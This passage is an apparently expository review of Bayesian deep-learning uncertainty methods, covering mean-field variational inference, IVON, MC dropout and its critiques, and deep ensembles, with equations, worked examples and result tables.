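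For a batch of $N$ examples, the variance of the gradient with one shared draw is $\alpha/N + \frac{N-1}{N}(\beta + \gamma)$. $\alpha$ is the variance for a single example, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much the shared draw correlates the errors of different examples. Flipout removes $\beta$, and Wen and colleagues found $\gamma$ too small to matter in any network they tried. If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0$, a batch of 8,192 has a variance of 0.0101 with a shared draw and 0.0001 with Flipout.

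Flipout needs two matrix multiplications where a shared draw needs one. In Bayes by Backprop on MNIST with batches of 8,192, Flipout took about a third as many steps as a shared draw, and each step needed about twice as much computation, for an overall speed-up of 1.5 times.

### What independence costs

Flipout speeds up the search but leaves the mean-field family unchanged, and that family attracted more serious objections. Trippe and Turner described one in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018). Many output-layer weights collapse to around zero, and this happens more as the network grows. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect on the predictions, so its incoming weights can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the complexity penalty. This pruning reduces the total penalty but removes units the network could have used, and simpler models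 that do not permit it often perform better.

*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that the KL term pulls every output weight towards zero as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, which does not happen in the true posterior. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) found in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that the data and the prior balance in very wide two-layer networks only if one rescales the KL term according to the ratio of observations to neurons. But rescaling changes the objective, so the result no longer approximates the original posterior.

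Another objection is that mean-field networks are too confident between separate clusters of training data, as *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported. The paper also found that the standard regression benchmarks do not reveal this overconfidence, and that a linearised version of the decades-old Laplace approximation did far better.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, then proved that the problem is unavoidable for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then at any point on the line closer to the origin than both, the variance of the output is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at each input, it cannot exceed about 0.14 at such a point, however far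 apart the inputs are. A similar limit holds for MC dropout.

Most of the proof rests on how variances add. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the weights are independent, each unit contributes its squared activation times the variance of its outgoing weight. A squared ReLU is flat and then curves upwards, and a sum of such curves cannot rise to a peak in the middle and fall again. Correlated weights could produce a peak, because their errors can cancel at the data without cancelling in the gap. (Uncertainty in the first layer adds another term, which the proof bounds separately.)

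Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test whether the true posterior would give high uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of points. The resulting uncertainty was much larger between the clusters than at them, and almost identical to that of an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible. The mean-field network was as confident in the gap as at the data, so its overconfidence came from the approximation, not the model or prior.

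### Does depth repair it?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, replied that these failures are limited to shallow networks. In a network without non-linearities, the layers' weight matrices multiply into one matrix. If two of its entries are $ab$ and $ac$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ independent, they still tend to vary together because they share $a$. Farquhar and colleagues showed that three layers of independent weights are enough to allow a correlation between any two entries. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any posterior predictive distribution arbitrarily closely.

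One experiment on small networks of about 1,000 parameters compared two Gaussian approximations to the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Both were fitted to samples drawn from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The correlated Gaussian fitted much better in shallow networks, but the difference almost disappeared as depth increased.

Their comparison of published results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is less convincing. They judged that SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights that ordinary training passes through, was only marginally worse calibrated without correlations. But its ECE was about twice as large without them, at 0.046 against 0.020 for one network and 0.057 against 0.028 for another.

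Foong and colleagues proved a similar theorem about the flexibility of deeper networks, so the two groups agreed that good mean-field solutions exist. They disagreed about whether training finds them, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their proof does not show that it does. On the two-cluster problem, Foong and colleagues found that standard deviations in the gap between the clusters were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a solution with appropriate uncertainty in the gap, optimising the variational objective removed that uncertainty. This is strong evidence that the objective partly causes the underestimated uncertainty, at least on small regression problems.

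Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), gives a more favourable example. Its three-layer network shows significant uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. Farquhar tried settings from 0.1 to 100 for the balance between prior and data, while Foong and colleagues left it at its Bayesian value, which may explain part of the disagreement.

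### Variational training of larger networks

For years variational methods also lagged behind ordinary training in accuracy and cost on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, set out to refute the belief that this was inherent. Their optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), still gives each weight an independent Gaussian, but it computes the spread from an estimate of curvature instead of adjusting $\rho$ by gradient descent:

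$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}}$$

Here $h$ is the curvature of the average loss per example, $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is a weight-decay constant that acts as the prior. The formula gives the same balance that Bayes by Backprop approaches gradually. An earlier method, VOGN, needed each example's squared gradient, which about doubled the compute used in training. IVON instead estimates $h$ by multiplying the batch gradient by the weight's deviation from its mean and dividing by $\sigma^2$. When the loss curves sharply, larger deviations produce larger gradients, and the average of these estimates equals the curvature. A single estimate can be negative, so an extra term in the update keeps $h$ positive.

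Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on about 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model, with 773 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.6 when trained with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. Training took nearly the same time with both methods.

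On ImageNet, IVON had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 for SGD. IVON's figures come from averaging the predictions of 64 sampled networks. With only the mean weights, its ECE was 0.035, hardly better than SGD's, so the improvement in calibration came mostly from the averaging, which multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

A smaller test on CIFAR-10 compared IVON with competing methods. The deep ensemble and Multi-IVON, an ensemble of separately trained IVON models, each had five networks.

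| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| MC dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Multi-IVON | 94.37% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop did worse than SGD on accuracy and calibration, so its poor reputation had some basis. IVON improved on both by a clear margin but lost to the deep ensemble on accuracy and NLL. Shen and colleagues write that Multi-IVON outperforms deep ensembles. It did on accuracy and NLL, but its calibration error was twice as high. Averaging five already well-calibrated models may have made its predictions underconfident.

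IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, and 773 million parameters is small for a current language model. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use IVON as a research tool. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses it to study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input.

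## Is dropout a form of Bayesian inference?

Gal and Ghahramani argued that training a network with dropout already fits an approximate posterior over its weights, and that using this posterior only requires continuing to drop units at test time. They claimed that many existing networks therefore did not need the extra parameters and training time of Bayes by Backprop.

### Matching two objectives

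Dropout keeps each unit with probability $p$ and sets it to zero otherwise, with a new random choice for every example and every pass. Setting unit $j$ to zero has the same effect as setting column $j$ of the next weight matrix to zero. The weight matrix that a given example meets is therefore

$$W = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

where $M$ contains the trained weights and each $z_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If a row of $M$ is (2, −1, 3) and $z$ is (1, 0, 1), the row becomes (2, 0, 3). Gal and Ghahramani used this distribution as $q(W)$, in place of the independent Gaussians of the mean-field method.

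The distribution $q$ approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. In a Gaussian process, a covariance function determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of each process into the next. Gal and Ghahramani chose a covariance function that multiplies a unit's activations at the two inputs and averages the product over the distribution of the unit's random weights. Averaging over $K$ random draws of the weights instead turns each Gaussian process into a network layer with $K$ hidden units and a prior over its weights.

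Dropout training already estimates the data term of the variational objective, with one random $z$ per example. The KL divergence from a Gaussian prior reduces approximately to a sum of squared weights. Scaled by a constant, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{-\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \widehat{W}_n)}{\tau} + \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau}\,\|M\|^2$$

with one such penalty for each layer. Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\tau$ is the precision of the noise, meaning one divided by its variance. The length-scale $l$ sets the prior, which gives each weight a variance of $1/l^2$, so a larger $l$ favours smoother functions. Ordinary dropout training minimises the average error plus weight decay, a penalty $\lambda\|M\|^2$. The two objectives agree if

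$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

In the appendix where Gal and Ghahramani simplify the KL term, $q$ starts as a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one around the trained weights and one around zero. Its KL divergence from the prior has no exact formula, so they approximate it for layers with many units. They then shrink the width $\sigma$ of both Gaussians towards zero to recover dropout, but in that limit the divergence becomes infinite. They therefore stop at a width so small that a computer would treat the remaining noise as zero. At $\sigma = 10^{-33}$, $\log \sigma$ is about −76, a constant that doesn't affect the training of $M$.

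### Predicting with dropout left on

The usual practice at test time is to multiply the weights by $p$ and make one prediction. MC dropout instead makes $T$ predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ for the same input, each with a new random $z$. Their mean is the prediction. For a single numerical output, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t\right)^2$$

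Suppose $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.000018$. The identity gives $\tau = 25$, so the noise variance is $1/\tau = 0.04$. If four passes return 1.6, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.4, their variance is 0.08. The prediction is then 2.0 with a total variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. The noise variance is the same for every input, so only the variance between passes can distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one.

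For classification, MC dropout averages the softmax probabilities from the forward passes. Ten passes can give a reasonable estimate of the mean, although Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for their plots. They note that the passes can run in parallel, so MC dropout need not be slower than ordinary dropout if the hardware has enough capacity.

### Carbon dioxide, a rotated digit and ten datasets

The carbon dioxide example in Gal's thesis also appears in the paper. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements, then had them extrapolate. With ReLU units, the spread of MC dropout's predictions grew with distance from the data. With tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded, and they drew a band of eight standard deviations instead of the two used in the other plots.

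They attribute the difference to the covariance function that each kind of unit implies. A simpler explanation is that ReLU activations can keep growing beyond the data, and omitting a unit with a large activation changes the output more. If so, the spread grows because activations are large rather than because data are missing.

In the second demonstration, a network trained on handwritten digits received 12 images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images in the middle, the logits of the competing classes overlapped over 100 passes, and the softmax output for a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani would expect a model to refer such images to a person for labelling. The theorem assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but this network used it only before the last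 fully connected layer, as was common for image networks.

The quantitative evidence comes from ten regression datasets. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with Graves's variational method (VI) and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), a 2015 method by Hernández-Lobato and Adams that uses a different approximation to the posterior. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. The scores are the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better, and the test log-likelihood, where higher is better. Four of the datasets give a fair picture:

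| Dataset | RMSE: VI | RMSE: PBP | RMSE: dropout | Log-lik.: VI | Log-lik.: PBP | Log-lik.: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete Strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein Structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

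Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Gal and Ghahramani's claim that it significantly outperformed both other methods on everything except the RMSE for Yacht is slightly too strong. On two datasets, all three methods have the same RMSE to the precision printed, and on Boston the RMSEs of dropout and PBP differ by 0.04, with standard errors of almost 0.2.

In October 2016 they corrected the standard errors for dropout, which an earlier version had reported as 4.5 times too large, for instance 0.85 instead of 0.19 for the RMSE on Boston. The factor is close to the square root of 20, the number of random splits for most datasets, so the earlier figures were probably standard deviations. The correction strengthens the case for dropout. On Concrete Strength, dropout's RMSE is 0.44 lower than PBP's, a difference more than three times the corrected standard error of 0.12 but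 smaller than the uncorrected one would have been.

It is less clear that the scores measure uncertainty from what the network has not learned. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the Boston experiment without dropout, an ordinary network with one well-chosen noise level had a log-likelihood of −2.59, within 0.02 of PBP. Dropout added 0.13. The drop rates were also very low, at 0.05 or 0.005, and at the lower rate 78% of forward passes omit none of the 50 hidden units. Changes to training and architecture mattered about as much as dropout. Ten times as many training passes through the data raised the Boston score from −2.46 to −2.39, and a second hidden layer brought it to −2.34.

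### Does the spread shrink with more data?

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that the spread of dropout's predictions need not narrow with more data.

A single weight shows the problem. With trained value $m$, it equals $m$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is

$$|m|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

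If $m = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 1 whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million, so more data can reduce the spread only by reducing $m$.

Suppose this weight is the whole network, the input is always 1, the correct output is 2, and the noise and the prior both have variance 1. When dropout removes the weight, the output is 0 whatever $m$ is, so only the passes that keep the weight affect $m$, and they pull it towards 2. In Gal and Ghahramani's objective, weight decay reduces $m$ to $2/(1 + 1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The reduction shrinks as $N$ grows, so the standard deviation under dropout rises from 0.83 after five examples to 0.99 after a hundred and 1.00 after a million. The standard deviation of the exact posterior falls from 0.41 to 0.10 to 0.001 over the same range.

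A real network has many units, and the effects of randomly dropping them partly average out. With a hundred such weights sharing the task, the standard deviation of the output falls to about 0.2. The standard deviation therefore depends on the width of the network, and more data still does not reduce it.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved the objection as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the entire dataset does not change the resulting distribution over predictions. The training loss is an average over the examples, so copying all of them leaves it unchanged and the same weights minimise it. Dropout at a fixed rate therefore gives the same uncertainty estimate whether the dataset contains each observation once or a thousand times.

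Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived. It also assumes a penalty on the weights that does not depend on $N$, while the penalty in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation shrinks as $N$ grows. But in the one-weight example, the shrinking penalty doesn't fix the method's problem, because it makes the spread larger.

Gal and Ghahramani had some evidence that the weights can compensate for the dropout rate. In their carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started training with different amounts of uncertainty and ended with nearly the same amount. But the dataset stayed at about 200 points, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as data accumulate.

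### Learning the dropout rate

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of this objection. They describe a degeneracy in networks with a fixed dropout rate: such a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it cannot shrink them to zero and still fit the data. They argue that the dropout rate is part of the approximate posterior, so training has to adjust it, and that the rate must go to zero as data accumulate.

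Earlier work had chosen the rate by trying several values on validation data, which is expensive for large networks and impractical when data keep arriving. To learn it by gradient descent, one needs the part of the KL divergence that depends on the rate. Let $r = 1 - p$ be the drop rate. For a layer with $K$ input units, the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,H(r), \qquad H(r) = -r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

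The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at $r = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. The objective divides the divergence by $N$, so with more data the push weakens and the likelihood drives the rate down.

One cannot differentiate through a choice between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version, the Concrete distribution, which computes from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1

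$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

and multiplies the unit by $1 - \tilde{z}$. With $r = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ makes $\tilde{z}$ almost 0, which keeps the unit, and $u = 0.9$ makes it 0.9997, which all but removes it. Since $\tilde{z}$ varies smoothly with $r$, backpropagation can adjust the rate along with the weights.

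Gal and colleagues tested the method on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points scattered around the line $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1. Their networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. As the data grew, epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached the true value. The fall in epistemic uncertainty counters the objection that the spread cannot respond to the amount of data.

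The straight-line experiment does not show that the spread shrinks at the right speed. The drop rates started near 0.5 and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000 points, even though a straight line has only two unknowns. Gal and colleagues explain that the rates collapse only once there is a lot of data relative to the size of the model. On handwritten digits, the rates of the first two layers converged to zero, while the later layers' rates changed relatively little.

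The one-weight network errs in the other direction by underestimating the uncertainty. Minimising the Concrete Dropout objective for five examples gives a drop rate of about 0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.026, where the exact posterior has 0.41. Omitting the only weight increases the loss so much that training lowers the drop rate almost to zero, which removes most of the uncertainty. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate improves the approximation as data accumulate, but doesn't guarantee how fast it improves or how close it is to exact inference.

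The practical gains were mixed. Concrete Dropout had a better log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four of nine regression datasets and a worse one on the other five, even after a final step refitted the noise level. Without that step, it was better on only one. A deep Gaussian process fitted by another method scored best on six of the nine, so dropout seems to lose a lot in approximating that model. In labelling the pixels of street scenes, the learned rate raised a standard measure of overlap only from 67.2 to 67.4, but calibration improved and nobody had to search for the rate by hand.

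### A divergence that does not exist

Even with a well-chosen rate, it is doubtful that dropout training minimises a KL divergence. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) examined this in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, and two of them had worked on the methods they criticised. Their criticism of ordinary dropout starts from the limit that Gal and Ghahramani avoided by stopping at $10^{-33}$.

The KL divergence is defined only if the posterior assigns some probability wherever $q$ does. Dropout puts all of a weight's probability on two values, 0 and $m$. The true posterior is continuous, so it gives both values zero probability. The same problem arises if a whole row of weights shares one random multiplier, because all of the row's probability then lies on a line, which also has zero probability under the posterior. In both cases the divergence is undefined, so no choice of $M$ can minimise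 it.

Hron and colleagues proved that the available repairs, which add a little noise or round the weights to a grid, are special cases of one limiting construction, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. It gives dropout training a well-defined objective, but this objective is no longer the divergence from the posterior, so a low value need not mean that $q$ resembles the posterior. For example, they approximated a full Gaussian by one confined to fewer dimensions. The best fit under the quasi-KL divergence came from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. This fit is a sensible summary of the distribution, but it gives no uncertainty in the discarded directions.

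Their other criticism concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers around 1 instead of switching them off. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* had justified it with a prior proportional to $1/|w|$. This prior gives equal mass to the range from 0.1 to 1, the range from 0.01 to 0.1, and so on without end, so its total mass near zero is infinite. If a weight of zero has positive likelihood, as it does in standard networks, the posterior's total mass is also infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

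Cutting off the prior at a small and a large value doesn't help much. In a classifier with one weight and one observation, Hron and colleagues showed that the posterior mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how one widens the limits. They concluded that Gaussian dropout is better understood as maximum likelihood with a penalty, which may still perform well. Ordinary dropout with a Gaussian prior doesn't have this problem.

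### What the approximate posterior looks like

Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that $q$ has many separate peaks and strong correlations between weights, which a mean-field Gaussian lacks. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, reply that dropout produces multiple peaks whatever the data. If the trained weights are (2, 3) and dropout applies to each separately, the peaks are at (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). Training can move the first point, but the other three follow from it, and they exist even if the true posterior has a single peak.

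Le Folgoc and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that adds up ten fixed bumps, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The model's exact posterior has a formula. Dropout produces $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible functions, none of which was the true function. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite for dropout, 3.19 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian they tried.

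They summarise this by saying that dropout assigns zero probability to the true model. Taken literally, this is also true of a Gaussian, which gives any exact point zero probability even if its density there is positive. But a Gaussian assigns some probability to every region around the true weights, however small, while dropout assigns none to a small enough region. Even that might be harmless if the predictions had about the right spread, and we can't tell whether they do from an infinite divergence.

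Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. The new model's prior allows each weight to be switched off. Training finds a single best value for the weights, but the data don't change the prior probability that a weight is switched off. On this view, MC dropout averages over randomness that the user put in.

They add that users typically choose $p$ to optimise a measure such as accuracy. This remains common. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) cites Gal and Ghahramani for the claim that dropout approximates the Bayesian predictive distribution, then chooses a drop rate of 12.5% because it maximises accuracy. The drop rate that maximises accuracy does not necessarily give the right amount of uncertainty.

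Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They used 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle. Uncertainty increased in the gap for both Bayesian models, but the spread of MC dropout's predictions was nearly constant throughout. A test with two-dimensional inputs gave the same result.

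For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a theorem already implied part of this. Along any straight line through the input space, the variance of MC dropout can only curve upwards, so it may grow towards the ends, as in the carbon dioxide plot, but cannot peak in the middle. Djupskås and colleagues used two hidden layers, where the theorem does not apply. They used a drop rate of 0.15 for all dataset sizes, so they did not test Concrete Dropout, and they say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects MC dropout altogether.

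They also trained dropout networks from several random starting points and pooled the predictions. The combined uncertainty did rise in the gap, because the networks' predictions differed more where there was little data.

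## How does a deep ensemble measure uncertainty?

A deep ensemble pools the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, and it doesn't require dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in a paper posted in 2016 and published in 2017. People had long averaged networks to gain accuracy, for instance in ImageNet and Kaggle competitions. As far as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues knew, nobody had tested whether the average also gives good uncertainty estimates or compared it with the leading Bayesian approximations.

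Lakshminarayanan and colleagues came to ensembles partly through dropout, which earlier work had described as averaging many networks that share weights. They found this description more plausible than the Bayesian one when nobody tunes the dropout rate on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. If dropout works because it averages networks, it makes sense to try averaging networks that share no weights. They presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative, but later papers such as *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) dispute that label.

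### Training the members

The recipe starts with the training loss, which should be a proper scoring rule. Classifiers need no change, because the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood. Regression networks usually output a single number and minimise its squared error, which gives them no way to express uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used a network with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, an idea from 1994. They treated the observed value as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance and minimised

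$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the prediction is wrong by 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.0 if the network predicts a variance of 1, about 1.2 if it predicts 4, and about 1.5 if it predicts 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. The network can't predict its exact error on each example in advance, so it learns the typical squared error for similar inputs.

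An optional step adds adversarial examples, which are training inputs altered slightly to make the network do worse. The fast gradient sign method computes one from an input $x$ and the loss $\ell$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell)$$

The method shifts every input value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. An input with $D$ values has $2^D$ possible combinations of ups and downs, far too many to try, so the method uses the gradient to find one where the loss is high. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1% of each input's range, or 2.55 for a pixel value between 0 and 255. The network then trains on both the original input $x$ and the shifted input $x'$ with the same label, which should make its predictions change more smoothly around the training data.

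The last step is to train $M$ networks, with $M = 5$ as the recommended default. Each starts from its own random weights and processes the training examples in its own random order. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel on different machines.

### Why every member sees all the data

A more traditional way to make the members of an ensemble differ is bootstrapping, which Kahn and colleagues used for their robots. From $N$ training examples, one draws $N$ times at random, putting each example back after it is drawn, and trains a member on the result. A given example has a probability of $1 - 1/N$ of missing any one draw, so it appears at least once with probability

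$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

Training a member this way on 50,000 images would use only about 31,600 different ones, some of them several times. Deep networks typically improve with more data, so each member would be weaker.

Losing data to resampling can be worthwhile for models with only one best solution. Two linear regressions fitted to the same data come out identical wherever their training starts, but resampling the data makes them differ. A neural network has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random initialisation and shuffling were enough in practice and that bootstrapping made performance worse. Another group had reported the same for accuracy in 2015.

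This argument is about performance. Bootstrapping has a statistical rationale, since it imitates the variation one would see with a fresh dataset, but random initialisation has no comparable rationale. Only experiments can show whether the ensemble's members disagree by the right amount.

### Combining the predictions

The ensemble gives every member equal weight and averages the predicted distributions. If three classifiers assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble assigns it 0.6. In regression, the average of several Gaussians is a mixture whose mean and variance are

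$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

Suppose three members predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5. The mean of the mixture is 2. Adding each member's variance to its squared mean gives 1.5, 4.5 and 9.5. The variance of the mixture is the average of these three numbers minus the square of the mixture's mean, 4, which comes to 1.167. This equals the average noise variance that the members predict, 0.5, plus the variance of their means around 2, 0.667. If all three had predicted a mean of 2, the variance of the mixture would have been 0.5.

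MC dropout's variance has the same two parts, noise and disagreement. But Gal and Ghahramani used one noise level for all inputs in a dataset, while each member of a deep ensemble predicts a noise level for each input.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance to make intervals easier to compute. This can mislead if the members' predictions fall into separate groups. If two members predict means of −3 and 3, each with variance 0.5, the single Gaussian peaks at 0, although 0 is more than four standard deviations from the mean under either member's prediction.

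Disagreement between members is not enough by itself to measure uncertainty, because it leaves out the noise in the data. People often trained several networks on squared error and used the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$. Learning the variance worked better, and the full ensemble worked better still, especially away from the data. On their largest regression dataset, which has about 515,000 examples, the spread gave intervals that should have contained 80% of the observations but contained only 20%. Networks trained on that many examples may agree closely about the mean even if individual outcomes vary widely around it.

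### Better likelihood, worse error

The regression experiments used the ten datasets on which Gal and Ghahramani had tested MC dropout, and the same small networks with one hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks without adversarial examples, which did not help significantly on these data. They took the dropout and PBP figures from the original papers. The table shows seven of the datasets and uses NLL instead of log-likelihood, so that lower is better throughout. The NLL can be negative because the probability density of a continuous output can exceed 1. The column for one network shows the result of a single ensemble member with a learned variance.

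| Dataset | RMSE: dropout | RMSE: ensemble | NLL: dropout | NLL: one network | NLL: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete Strength | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy Efficiency | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval Propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power Plant | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
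| Protein Structure | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Across the ten datasets, the ensemble had a better NLL than dropout on eight but a worse RMSE on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the ensemble's RMSE as slightly worse on some datasets, which understates the difference. It was 26% higher than dropout's on Energy and 42% higher on Yacht Hydrodynamics (1.58 against 1.11).

They attribute this to the training loss. The NLL divides each squared error by twice the predicted variance, so an error of 2 adds 2.0 to the loss if the variance is 1 but only 0.5 if it is 4. Training can therefore fit the mean less closely where the network predicts a high variance. Their supplementary results only partly support this explanation. Five networks trained on squared error had a better RMSE than the deep ensemble on Energy (1.61) and Concrete (5.73, still worse than dropout), but a much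 worse one on Yacht (2.78).

The error bars in the published table also make dropout's lead in RMSE look less certain than it was. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues copied dropout's figures with the error bars that Gal and Ghahramani later corrected, such as 0.85 for the RMSE on Boston. Those error bars were standard deviations across the random splits of the data, which are larger than the standard error of the average. The ensemble's error bars are probably standard deviations too, since they are of similar size (1.00 on Boston).

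On Concrete, for instance, the RMSE in the table is 5.23 ± 0.53 for dropout and 6.03 ± 0.58 for the ensemble. The ranges overlap, and both numbers are in bold. If the ensemble's 0.58 is a standard deviation over 20 splits, its standard error is about 0.13, compared with a corrected 0.12 for dropout. The gap of 0.80 is then more than four times the standard error of the difference. On the same assumption, dropout is also clearly ahead on Energy and Yacht, but not on Boston.

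The NLL comparison changes much less. The ensemble's large leads on Energy, Kin8nm and Naval were clear even with the inflated error bars, and the differences on Boston, Concrete, Power Plant and Wine Quality are smaller than one standard error with either set of bars.

### Did the ensemble win, or the learned variance?

The deep ensemble differed from the methods it was compared with in two ways: it averaged several networks, and it let the noise vary from one input to the next. The second difference alone can have a big effect on the likelihood. Suppose two models predict identical means, and the true noise variance is 0.1 for half of the inputs and 1.9 for the other half. The best single noise variance is 1.0. A model that uses it for every input will have an NLL about 0.42 higher than a model that uses the correct variance for each input, even though neither model averages several networks.

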